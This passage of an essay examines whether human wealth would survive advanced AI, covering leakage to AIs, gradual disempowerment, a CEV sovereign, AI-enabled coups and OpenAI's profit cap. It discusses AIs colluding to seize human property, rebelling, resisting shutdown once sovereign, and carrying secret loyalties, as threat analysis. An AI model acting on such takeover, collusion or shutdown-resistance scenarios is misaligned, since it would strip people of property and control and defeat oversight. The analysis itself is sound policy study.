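Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually reduces the human share to almost nothing, but if the leak is small, this could take longer than the economy can keep growing. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so energy use can double only 44 times before it reaches that limit. If wealth grew in step with energy use, a 1% leak would still leave people with 80% of all wealth when the economy had captured all the Sun's power.

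A 50% leak would matter much sooner if growth were faster. Ten doublings take about 234 years at 3% growth, but 42 years at the 18% in one of Korinek's AGI scenarios. Millidge thinks that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. We can infer little about AIs from that figure, because the newcomers who capture the rest are people. Founders and skilled employees own their talents and can demand a share of what they create, but a machine that belongs to somebody cannot unless the law or its own power allows it to.

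The calculation also assumes that human and AI wealth would otherwise grow at the same rate. AIs might save more, since they would have no families to support. Suppose AIs started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 18% a year while people's grew by 10%, the same rates as for the two families in the last section. Even with no leak, the AIs would own about 25% of all wealth after 50 years and 92% after 100.

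Payments from AIs to people could stop the decline in the human share of wealth. Suppose half of people's new wealth leaked to AIs, but people received 10% of the new wealth from AIs' own capital, perhaps through the stakes that Assadi suggested for developers. The human share would settle where the two flows were equal, at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, and stay there as long as AIs kept paying.

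### The landed aristocracy

Millidge's historical evidence is the decline of Europe's landowning nobles. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the capital and dominated politics. The new factories, canals and railways needed enormous investment, so the nobles seemed well placed to own the new economy. Within 100 to 200 years, they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, in some without a revolution.

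Some readers objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. That impression is partly survivorship bias, because people notice the families that kept their estates and forget those that lost them. Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles in the eighteenth century, about 2% of its population, and far fewer people can live on inherited land today. But many noble families lost their land to revolutions and land reforms, so their losses are better evidence that legal protection of property can fail than that owners gradually lose their wealth while it holds.

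The surviving nobles show how a family can grow richer while its share of the economy shrinks. If a family's estate doubled in value while the national economy grew tenfold, the family would be twice as rich, but its share would have fallen by four-fifths. Some nobles did better by investing in industry.

Industrialists are a poor comparison for AI because nobody owned them and they worked for themselves. If aristocrats had held 90% of the capital, and 90% of industrialists and workers had been devoted to making aristocrats richer, the aristocracy would probably have stayed in charge through the Industrial Revolution. Paul Christiano points out in *Machine intelligence and capital* that machines, unlike people, can belong to whoever produces them.

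### Could owners use AIs of their own?

Loyal AIs would help with most of the five problems. They could find promising new companies, estimate what each tenant could pay and monitor managers for small shareholders. Trammell and Patel's scenario, in which investors own the AI entrepreneurs, relies on something like this.

To keep their property, people would need AIs that are both loyal and competitive. If safe AIs were slower or more expensive than independent ones, their owners' share of wealth would gradually shrink. Mowshowitz also expects that if AIs are allowed to own any capital, those told to seek the best returns will earn them, and AIs will end up owning all capital.

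Millidge would therefore keep AIs from becoming independent. He would allow agents that carry out limited tasks under human supervision, but not AIs that pursue long-term goals and can copy themselves, trade and support themselves. He sees little commercial reason to build the second kind. This is doubtful, because an AI that can be trusted with a year-long project is likely to be worth more than one that needs new instructions every morning, as is true of employees.

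His remedy is nearly the opposite of Assadi's. Giving AIs property rights might make robbery less attractive to them, but it would also let them keep any wealth that leaked to them. Banning AI ownership would prevent this in law, but an AI that wanted property would then have nothing to lose by rebelling. The better policy depends on how reliable alignment turns out to be. If people can keep AIs loyal for generations, they have little reason to let them own anything. If not, people may be safer owning a smaller share that AIs have reason to respect than claiming everything and giving AIs no reason to respect the claim.

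Mowshowitz suspects that if people lost their wealth too slowly, AIs would eventually join together to seize it while still respecting one another's property. Politically weak groups that held a large share of a country's wealth have often had it seized in this way.

### Gradual disempowerment

The law might stop protecting people as they became less useful. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and several colleagues, makes this argument, and Kulveit summarised it in his reply to Trammell and Patel. Governments have needed human officials to make decisions and human soldiers and police to carry out orders, and they have had to worry about revolts and elections. Kulveit expects AI to weaken all of these restraints at about the same time as it reduces labour's share of income. This could happen without any AI rebelling. Each government department could replace its staff with machines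 because they did the work better, until the state could run without the consent of its property owners.

Trammell and Patel considered a version of this problem and suggested that real power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. Ordinary people might keep some of that power, they suggested, because AI could make dangerous weapons such as engineered viruses easier to obtain. They wanted people to have enough power to demand a say in the world's laws, but not enough to devastate the world. They compared this to how people once stayed fit by working but now go to the gym because most work is sedentary.

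Kulveit's answer is persuasive. A virus kills people but does little harm to a government that runs on computers. If the threat of a virus did work, the government would have a strong reason to keep the population small and closely watched, so ordinary people would be safer if it did not see them as a danger.

Kulveit also objects that economists treat people's preferences as fixed. Culture shapes much of what people want, and AIs may come to produce most culture. A shareholder could then keep all her shares and vote freely at every meeting, but her property would no longer give her much independent influence, because AIs would have taught her what to want.

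### Living well on a smaller share

The table shows that people could lose most of their share and still become much richer. If their wealth grew 58-fold and the population did not grow, the average person could afford far better medicine, housing and entertainment than today. Millidge expects living standards to rise during a peaceful transition, perhaps for decades or centuries.

Whether greater wealth would let people buy more depends on what they want to buy, because the supply of land is fixed. If the price of land rose as fast as total wealth, it would be 1,024 times higher after ten doublings, and people with 58 times their original wealth could buy only about 6% as much land as before. Energy prices could rise in the same way if AIs wanted all the energy they could get. People would then have plenty of manufactured goods but be unable to outbid AIs for the land under their houses.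 Those who already owned their homes could stay, as long as the law still protected them and they could pay any tax on the land.

Some people who accept Millidge's forecast do not think the outcome would be bad. One reader of his essay argued that AIs with goals and plans of their own may deserve a share of the future as much as human children do. On this view, a peaceful loss of control resembles parents handing over to the next generation. The reader added that many individual aristocrats gained from industrialisation even as their class declined.

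Another reader asked whether this amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, since people could make any outcome acceptable by learning to value the winners. The comparison with children also assumes that the affection is mutual. Parents who give their children the family house usually expect to be welcome there, but nobody yet knows whether AIs would feel similar affection for people who had become poor by AI standards and could do nothing for them.

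## What would a sovereign AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition do with private wealth?

An AI could also end private fortunes because it cared about people. The AIs in the last section either wanted resources for themselves or left property alone because of the law or their own interests. Suppose instead that a superintelligence's only aim was to do what humanity would want on reflection. It would have no use for anybody's money, but it might find no good reason for one person to have a million times as much as another. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004) proposes the best-known design for such an AI, and some of the people who say that wealth won't matter after AGI have this design in mind.

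### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AIs by how much they do without being asked. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own judgement, in pursuit of goals that may be broad and long-range. Even an AI that did an ordinary office job without waiting for orders would be a sovereign. A sovereign could settle what happens to private wealth only if it were powerful enough to decide how the whole world uses its resources.

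Money could buy an oracle's answers or a genie's services if whoever controlled the AI was willing to sell them. A sovereign takes no orders, so a rich person would have nobody to pay for its services. Wealth could influence it only while its builders were choosing its goals, or later if those goals gave weight to who owned what.

Bostrom sees little difference between genies and sovereigns, and thinks each kind of AI could more or less do the work of the others. If a genie's owners commanded it to do whatever humanity would want, it would become a sovereign.

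### Whose wishes count, and how much

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was.

CEV applies the same idea to everyone and to much harder questions. The AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed, then estimate how their opinions would change as they learned facts, thought for longer and argued with one another. It would leave out desires people would disown. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes hatred never justifies killing, Steve's death is not part of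 Fred's volition.

Coherent extrapolated volition starts from everyone alive at the time, about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. He insists that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He disliked a reader's suggestion to give the wise more weight, because programmers who chose the test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. The same objection applies to weighting people by wealth. The AI would examine what people want and have no reason to look at their bank balances, so a billionaire's wishes would start with the same weight as a cleaner's.

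CEV gives everyone equal weight at the start, but it does not simply follow the majority. Yudkowsky calls a wish coherent when many people would hold it strongly and without contradicting themselves, and few would strongly disagree. A clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a mild and muddled one held by 60%. He would also require more agreement for the AI to steer people towards one particular future than for it to prevent something.

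These rules could help the rich, who are few but might care a great deal. If 60% of people mildly preferred to spread wealth more evenly and 10% firmly opposed it, the opponents might block the change without spending any money. But someone who cannot afford medicine for a child may care more about spreading wealth than a billionaire cares about an extra billion. And rich people's objections would count only if they still held them after learning more and thinking longer.

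Yudkowsky revised this part of the scheme before he finished the essay, because he worried that nobody could correct the programmers' early mistakes if every change needed broad agreement. He therefore treated the rules about balance as something people might choose later, and CEV itself as a starting procedure. It would mainly find out what humanity wants to replace it with, which might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. So CEV could set up a body to decide who should own what.

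If people's wishes diverged, the AI would leave options open and wait for them to decide. If humanity turned out to want nothing coherent at all, the AI should report this and stop. Yudkowsky would then let the programmers try perhaps two other definitions of what people want, but trying sixteen in search of a result they liked would be rigging the outcome.

### What the proposal says about property

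Yudkowsky mentions property directly only once, writing "Maybe humanity will abandon private property" in a list of things that future people might do and that would shock people today. He is not predicting it. He argues that any good future will contain something that would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800. Property fits this comparison well, because Americans in 1800 could legally own other people, a large category of wealth that moral progress has since removed.

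Yudkowsky also discusses a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. He replies that he deletes people's own names from any advice they give him about what a superintelligence should do. Dennis then has to recommend a general policy, and nobody else would recommend giving the world to Dennis.

Dennis could pass this test by recommending that people get power in proportion to their wealth, since that policy names no one. If he is the richest man alive, it serves him nearly as well as his original request. Requiring Dennis to give his advice without knowing how rich he was would rule the policy out. Yudkowsky does not require this, but his rule that nobody's wishes start with extra weight has the same effect.

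Another of his examples shows that CEV could strengthen property rights. He worries that selfish people might agree to let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, even create innocent minds and torture them. That rule would amount to an unlimited property right, and it would harm none of the people whose wishes counted.

The starting procedure has no list of rights to prevent either extreme. Yudkowsky guesses that people would soon add a bill of rights, but he refuses to write one because he expects he would get at least three in ten rights wrong. The remaining safeguard is a person he calls the Last Judge, who might look at the predicted outcome before launch and say only yes or no.

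A judge who saw a world without private property would find it hard to tell whether the extrapolation had gone wrong or had reached a moral advance that looked wrong to the judge, as the abolition of slavery did to many people in 1800. *Superintelligence 15* raises a practical problem with all such previews. The future is too large to describe in full, so the AI has to pick out the features that might bother the judge. If it misunderstands what people value, it may fail to identify them.

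CEV does not take wealth as an input, but it could still lead the AI to protect property, because people might conclude on reflection that they wanted secure ownership or wanted old promises kept. Wealth might also have some indirect influence. The extrapolation begins with the minds people have today, which rich people's newspapers, schools and advertisements have helped to form. The AI would also have to model people influencing one another. Yudkowsky says it might ignore kinds of influence people would reject, such as trashy television, but he does not say whether a rich person inside the model could still gain influence by buying a newspaper company.

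### What would people want on reflection?

Some disagreements about property are about facts. People who believe that high taxes would make everyone poorer might change their minds if they learned otherwise, and so might people who believe the opposite. Full automation would greatly weaken one of the usual arguments for large fortunes, because nobody would need the prospect of wealth as a reason to work. People who understood this would have to defend unequal wealth on other grounds, such as liberty or the duty to keep promises.

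The simplest argument against preserving fortunes is that who was rich on the day the AI took over would depend partly on luck. One engineer might be much richer than another because the company she joined in 2021 happened to succeed. An AI that cared about both engineers would have no obvious reason to make that gap permanent.

This argument works well against an inheritance or a windfall from shares in an AI company, but less well against a nurse's savings. A nurse might have given up holidays for thirty years because the law and her pension fund entitled her to spend the money later, while her neighbour took the holidays. If the AI gave them equal amounts, the nurse could fairly complain that she had made this sacrifice for a promise nobody kept. CEV might therefore treat the same sum differently depending on how its owner got it. A superintelligence might be able to investigate the origin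 of every fortune, which a court could hardly do.

Selfish wishes about property would mostly cancel out. A rich woman wants to keep her estate, her neighbour wants it too, and nobody else wants either of them to have it. Wishes about general rules can add up, because millions of people can share the wish that promises be kept or that nobody be left poor. Yudkowsky makes the same point about love and hatred. Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hated each other, so their wishes conflicted, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other.

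A selfish majority could still do great harm. Yudkowsky describes a case where 80% of people form one coherent group and vote to exclude the other 20%. If they did this to split the world's wealth equally among themselves, each would get 25% more than if everyone shared it equally. He calls this a real possibility and would not change the procedure to prevent it.

### Ignored, honoured for a time or shared equally

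The AI might ignore existing holdings. It could then provide people directly with what they need and want, using its own internal accounts instead of prices, as the imagined planner did. People could still use money among themselves for fun, but their old balances would not affect what the AI did.

With equal shares, by contrast, people could still own and trade things. If the world's wealth is $500 trillion and its population is 8.2 billion, an equal share is about $61,000. An equal division would cut the share of the world's wealth held by somebody with $1 million about 16-fold. Somebody with $10,000 would gain about sixfold, and a trillionaire's share would fall by a factor of about 16 million.

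People whose share of the world's wealth shrinks won't necessarily be poorer if the total grows enough. The millionaire would break even if total wealth grew 16-fold, and a billionaire if it grew 16,000-fold. The following table assumes that total wealth, measured by what it can buy, grows 100-fold. The last column shows a compromise in which everyone gets back the value of what they owned before and the AI divides the rest equally.

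| Wealth before | Same share of the total | Equal shares | Old value returned, rest shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1 million | $6.1 million | $6.0 million |
| $1 million | $100 million | $6.1 million | $7.0 million |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $6.1 million | $1.006 billion |
| $1 trillion | $100 trillion | $6.1 million | $1 trillion |

The compromise takes only 1% of the total, and no one is worse off than before. If most people cared even a little about keeping promises to savers, CEV might well choose something like it. Owners of AI shares would object that they bought a claim on future growth, and that paying them last year's price breaks the promise. The compromise would also let the trillionaire outbid almost everyone else for the best beaches.

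If people could trade and save their equal shares, those who reinvested more of their income would become richer than the others, like the thriftier of the two families in the earlier example. The AI would have to decide whether to allow this. People would have little reason to save if it redivided everything equally every few years, but large fortunes would eventually return if it divided everything only once.

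An AI that gave everyone their own share at the start, and then didn't interfere with how they used it, would be following what Yudkowsky calls individual volition. He accepts this as a possible final arrangement but not as a starting point. He argues that a collective decision can create private domains, but people who start with private domains have no way to return to a collective decision if the boundaries turn out to be wrong.

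The AI could also honour existing fortunes for a while. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that benevolent superintelligences might remove inequality immediately, or might give the wealthy "a generation or two" to enjoy their position so that they didn't feel robbed. How gradual this would feel depends on the size of the fortune. Suppose the AI halved everybody's distance from the equal share every ten years. After 50 years, the person who started with $1 million would have about one and a half times an equal share, which hardly anyone would notice, but the trillionaire would still have over 500,000 times as much as an equal share. To bring the trillionaire down to twice an equal share in that time, the AI would have to halve the gap about every two years.

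CEV might also leave existing property alone because people could not agree on what to do with it. Yudkowsky thought it should perhaps provide emergency first aid to civilisation and let people do the rest. It could cure diseases and prevent wars but leave courts and share registers as they were. But in a fully automated economy, owners might receive nearly all the income unless somebody redistributed it, so an AI that waited for agreement would help the people who were already rich.

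### A dispute about the builders

In 2023, a commenter on *how to hopefully ethically make money off of agi*, a LessWrong conversation about investing, wrote that economics won't matter much if AGI goes well. Another replied that even great abundance has limits, and that people had better enter the new era with money or rich friends because they would no longer be able to earn their way up.

The first commenter accepted that resources would remain scarce, but expected an aligned superintelligence to allocate them better than any system people could design, though people might still "play at money". The second asked what goal the AI would be allocating resources for. This commenter argued that somebody has to choose the goal, and that people with money have always had more say in such choices. Using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API costs money, and the commenter expected that using an AGI would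 too.

The reply was that GPT-4 had not taken over the world. The first commenter expected that a single AI would at some point take over and pursue whatever goal its builders had given it. The builders are unlikely to write that people should control the future in proportion to their present wealth, and much more likely to ask for a world that people would call good under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

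The second commenter compared this to the Russian Revolution of 1917. They said earlier property would certainly be no help if somebody tore down the existing order to impose a utopia, but that many people would consider that a bad outcome, and it made no sense to prepare only for that.

Both commenters were partly right. If builders could choose any goal, few would choose to reward wealth as such, because they would have no reason to favour a rich stranger. But builders need enormous amounts of money before they have anything to launch, as Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power show, and the people who supply it expect something in return. Builders could also choose a goal that neither commenter mentioned, such as having the AI follow the company's own specification.

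A CEV sovereign could cancel every share certificate in the world, so the comparison with 1917 is a fair warning about savings. The comparison fits less well with how owners would lose their wealth, because the Bolsheviks imposed their own plan on people who had not agreed to it, while CEV is meant to find out what people would agree to. A dispossessed owner might not care about the difference, especially if the only evidence of this agreement was the AI's own calculation.

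Another commenter argued that nobody can hedge against a global revolution, so investors can mostly ignore the possibility when they price assets. If that is correct, the high prices of AI shares are weak evidence of whether people expect fortunes to survive. Investors who saw an even chance that a CEV sovereign would cancel all holdings would still choose among shares by what each would pay if the holdings survived.

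### Owners who can refuse

CEV counts people equally regardless of what they can offer or threaten, whereas a bargain gives each side at least what it would get without a deal. Suppose a tenth of the population owns the chips and power stations needed to build a sovereign AI. If everyone cooperates, the future is worth 100 units. If they fail to agree, the owners keep 30 and everyone else shares 10, because conflict and delay waste the rest.

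An equal division per person would give the owners 10 units, so selfish owners would refuse to take part. The mathematician John Nash proposed solving such problems by maximising the product of the two sides' gains over what they would have without a deal. If the owners get x, the product is (x − 30)(90 − x), which is largest when x is 60. The owners would receive 60 units and everybody else 40. Present wealth would then greatly affect the outcome, even though nobody believed the owners deserved more.

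The owners have this power only before the launch. A sovereign that could build its own power stations would no longer need their consent, so they would want a guarantee in advance. Whether the AI kept the bargain would depend on how its builders wrote its goals. A pure CEV sovereign would honour it only if humanity as a whole, on reflection, wanted to keep a promise a few people made on its behalf.

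The first LessWrong commenter also relied on a bargain of this kind, but one that rewarded help instead of ownership. The commenter thought that anyone who helped to slow AI down might earn a share of the goals that the eventual builders gave their AI, because those builders would have succeeded thanks to the extra time. The idea comes from a theory of rational choice in which people repay their helpers even when nobody can force them to, because the helpers acted only in the expectation of being repaid. On this view, money could buy influence after AGI only if it was spent beforehand on making AGI go well. But this conflicts with Yudkowsky's rule, because if the programmers deserve no extra votes, their helpers should not get any either.

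Yudkowsky's practical reason for counting everyone equally was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over what went into the AI. He imagined terrorists writing a superintelligence. He would advise them not to trust their present opinions and to include the whole world, and he thought they would give him the same advice. This is a good argument for people who disagree about religion, because each side expects the others to agree with it once they know more. It is weaker for the rich, who know they would lose most of their share in an equal division. They might still accept it if the alternative was a race in which a rival could take everything.

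### The case for continuity

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, address existing holdings more directly. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever their initial views, without defending a particular theory of justice. One consideration they identify is continuity, which covers both keeping order and avoiding unnecessarily large shifts in who has wealth and power.

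Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Concentration means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal, until in the extreme case one person owns everything. Permutation means that people's present position becomes a worse guide to their future one, as it would if fortunes were reassigned at random. An equal division would remove concentration completely, but it would also make present rank useless as a predictor. So continuity counts partly for equal shares and partly against them. They note that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want to reduce inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor changed places with the rich.

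Their support for continuity depends on people disliking such shifts, either on moral grounds or because they expect to lose. A millionaire therefore has more reason to want continuity than somebody with nothing. Continuity is also only one of several considerations. They argue that everyone alive at the time should share in the benefits, because everyone will have borne the risk. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would die with everybody else if it went wrong.

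They also argue that when resources are vast, whether the powerful are at least slightly generous matters more than whether they are very generous. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, for example, 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year, and the other 95% could stay with existing owners. This would meet the demand for a decent minimum while preserving enormous inequality. People with simple tastes might not mind, but it would be a bad outcome for anyone who wanted an equal say in the future.

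Bostrom and colleagues' approach differs from CEV in who decides how much continuity matters. They advise governments, companies and other people who will make policy themselves, so they weigh continuity before anyone has built the AI. Under CEV, continuity would matter only as much as people on reflection wanted it to. If people wanted a lot of it, the two approaches could lead to the same result.

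### Would anyone build it?

No company or government is known to be building a CEV sovereign. Alexander thinks this is because an AI company always has an interest in telling its AI to follow the company, and a government that steps in will want the AI to follow the government. He adds in Astral Codex Ten that even a selfless company might have good reason not to build one. Nobody can be sure how well they have aligned an AI, so the company may want to be able to switch it off, and a sovereign that had taken over the world might prevent that.

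Alexander thinks that most scenarios in which a benevolent AI takes charge depend on an objective morality that any sufficiently intelligent being would accept. CEV does not depend on one, because the AI would take its aims from what people would want. But the AI's builders would have to be willing to give up control, so his point about self-interest still applies.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also needs technology that nobody has. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the difficulty of implementing it among its main problems, along with the possibility that human values don't converge. The page also says that Yudkowsky considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, which is a little too strong. He joked in the essay that it was already out of date, but he had abandoned the confusion between a procedure for choosing a future and a description of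 a pleasant future to live in, rather than CEV itself.

A rule about property might be easier to extrapolate than most things, because the AI would not have to predict what each individual wanted. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, without knowing which people. But the answer could depend on how far the AI extrapolated. People might want their pensions protected after a week of thought, but find owning things as strange after the equivalent of a thousand years as we find owning a title to govern a village. Yudkowsky would give less weight to distant wishes that people today could not understand, but he gives no formula for how much less.

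Finally, somebody has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate, and Yudkowsky admits that leaving this to humanity is itself a choice. He would begin with living humans and let them choose whether to include chimpanzees. If digital minds were included and every mind were entitled to an equal share of the world's wealth, somebody who made nine digital copies of themselves could claim ten shares. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the same problem with votes, and mention a rule under which new minds would divide their creator's vote instead of each receiving their own. Applied to wealth, that rule would stop people from multiplying their claims, but it would also make a mind's share depend on its family, as inherited wealth does now.

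The people who first control a superintelligence will probably make these choices, if anyone does. They could begin with an AI that obeys them and later order it to follow CEV. But by then they would control the world's most powerful technology, and they would have to give up that control for the same vote as everyone else.

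## What would wealth be worth if a few people, a company or a state controlled the AI?

The first people to control a superintelligence might decide to keep that control. Their AI would then enforce whatever property rules they chose, and other people's fortunes would be worth only what those rules allowed. The outcome would depend largely on how many people shared control and whether they still needed anyone else.

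### Rule by a few

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Military or political leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to them. The heads of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others came to rely on. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy and persuasion to gain power until nobody could stop them.

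*AI-enabled coups* points out that dictators have always relied on other people to stay in power. A dictator has to keep his officers and officials content, partly by letting them keep what they own. But a ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines could take anyone's property.

A ruler might still leave most property alone, out of habit or because prices are a convenient way to share things out. But people would then keep their property only as long as they pleased the ruler. Kokotajlo similarly suggested that favour with the leaders of an AGI project might matter more than savings. He imagined AI servants throughout the economy that talked to everybody and judged who was in favour. A billionaire who had once sued the ruler could end up worse off than a poorer person who was the ruler's friend. Money might buy favour while the future rulers still needed funds, but nobody could force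 them to return it once they were in power.

A reader of *AI-enabled coups* doubted that people who used AI to seize power would keep it. These rulers would have to trust their AIs and could hardly use other people to supervise the systems, so an AI with its own aims could easily take power from them. The rulers' friends would then lose their privileges too.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects check their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several outside parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would help protect property as well as democracy, because leaders would still depend on people who could refuse to help them.

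### A company that follows its published rules

Scott Alexander thinks money could survive if developers succeed at the kind of alignment they already attempt. OpenAI, for example, publishes a specification of how its models should behave and trains them to follow it. Alexander expects later versions to contain similar instructions, such as to serve users well, obey national law and accept changes from a corporate board. The government would probably demand seats on that board once it understood the military importance of AI.

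Policymakers would then ask obedient superintelligences how to get through the transition safely, and follow their advice. The policymakers and the heads of the AI companies would be rich and have an interest in keeping the present order. Anyone who wanted to replace it would have little time and would face the usual difficulties of starting a revolution. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten that if several AI companies limited one another's power, nobody could form a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government. New institutions would therefore grow out of the old ones and might keep using money.

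Alexander defended this view in an online debate about whether AI shares could one day buy galaxies. One critic replied that somebody has to write the specification and design the board. Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to important posts, and the head of an AI company already makes many such appointments. The prospect of a trillion dollars also might not satisfy someone who could rule everything.

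Alexander answered that a chief executive who wanted the AI's personal loyalty would have to say so in a public document or organise a conspiracy. He compared the conspiracy to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. The chief executive would need to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, then retrain every important model, probably over months, without anybody alerting the government. The company would also need a decisive lead over all its rivals. Unlike Stalin's critics, whom he could have killed, safety researchers who distrusted OpenAI's leadership have left and founded competitors.

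This is a good argument against a lone conspirator, but a company's staff might go along with a plan that benefited all of them at everyone else's expense. Another participant suggested that a leader could proceed in small steps, each harmless by itself, and keep the ability to replace the specification at the last moment. The staff's power to refuse will also shrink as AI takes over more of their work, which is already happening at Anthropic. Alexander considered whether a leader could wait until AIs did most of the alignment work, but thought this required implausible assumptions about who would have permission to change what.

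The participants also disagreed about *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Alexander and Kokotajlo helped write. In one of its endings, an oversight committee of government and business leaders controls the superintelligence. One reader took this to mean that the committee had displaced the shareholders, as industrialists once displaced the landed gentry. Alexander replied that some members might be among the largest shareholders, and that a group drawn from the existing elite could keep money for the same reasons elites keep it now. Wealth still exists in the story because the committee allows it, and an ordinary investor would have no way to object if the committee changed its mind.

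### Would the winners divide the proceeds by shares?

One participant in the debate thought there was an over 90% chance that a superintelligence, if anyone builds one, will not care about property rights. It might pursue its own aims, follow something like what humanity would want if it were better informed (its "coherent extrapolated volition"), or obey a single person. The participant still thought present shares could matter in some of the remaining cases.

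Suppose a company's directors control an obedient superintelligence and decide to divide the reachable universe into regions. Each region's owner may do almost anything there except, for example, torture simulated people or endanger everyone else. The directors need a rule for how large each region should be, and the share register already provides one. Shareholders elected the directors, who are legally expected to serve them, and it would seem unfair to exclude shareholders who were not in the room. Game theorists would call the register a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people can settle on because each expects the others to choose it too.

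Another participant answered that people willing to betray humanity would have no reason to spare the shareholders. Conspirators would more naturally take equal shares, and they would probably be the engineers who understood the system rather than the directors.

The arithmetic supports this answer. If seven founders each own 2% of a company, dividing the proceeds by shares gives each founder 2% and outsiders 86%. If the founders split everything equally among themselves, each would get about 14%. They would have a selfish reason to divide the proceeds by shares only if they owned most of the company or still needed the other owners' help. Even the participant who defended shares put the chance that all the shareholders would divide the proceeds at around 1–2%.

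### OpenAI's cap on returns

AI companies and researchers have proposed several ways to decide in advance who will gain from AI. OpenAI proposed limiting what investors could earn. In 2020 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anyone could ever reach. He added that one group of investors certainly should not have all of this (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

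OpenAI (2019) had already capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. It negotiated the cap with each investor and expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Alexander guesses in Astral Codex Ten that the plan was to repay investors with a small share of the proceeds and distribute the rest as a basic income. He considers this about as socially responsible as an AI company can be.

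The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its claim to the excess for its 26% stake in the 2025 restructuring. According to OpenAI, Microsoft then held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the limits on all its investors' returns added up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received nothing until the investors had been paid that amount.

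| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The shares are better for the Foundation than the old cap if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and they can pay for charity sooner. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But the cap was meant for the case in which one company captured a large part of the world's wealth, and the public would then have received far more under the cap.

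The Foundation will also get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This could make up some of the difference, but OpenAI has not published how many shares it would get, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The cap may have been weakening even before OpenAI dropped it. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would reach about 620 times after ten years. The cap would have grown faster than the whole economy even in Korinek's scenario of 18% annual growth.

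At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation granted about $41 million that year, about a dollar for every $4,000 it held, although OpenAI's restructuring finished only in October. It has committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks.

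OpenAI's shareholders have less control than their stakes suggest. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board had eight members at the time of the restructuring, appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Bracy (2026) notes in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share would preserve this power even if the Foundation sold its entire 26% stake. The other investors could therefore become very rich without gaining any say over what the AI does.

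The history of the cap also suggests that such promises are unreliable when the company that makes them can revise them. In 2019 OpenAI reserved the right to update its structure as the world changed, and it changed it in 2025. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to undo the conversion. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that a judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence. After talks with them, OpenAI let the nonprofit keep control, which it might otherwise have lost.

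### The Windfall Clause

A contract that outsiders could enforce would be harder to revise. In 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if those profits become extremely large compared with the world economy. Companies would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would cost them little when they made it.

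The company would give away a larger fraction of its profits as they grew. It might owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion and the company earned $5 trillion, it would owe $9 billion at the 1% rate and $800 billion at the 20% rate. Divided equally among 8 billion people, the total would be about $100 each.

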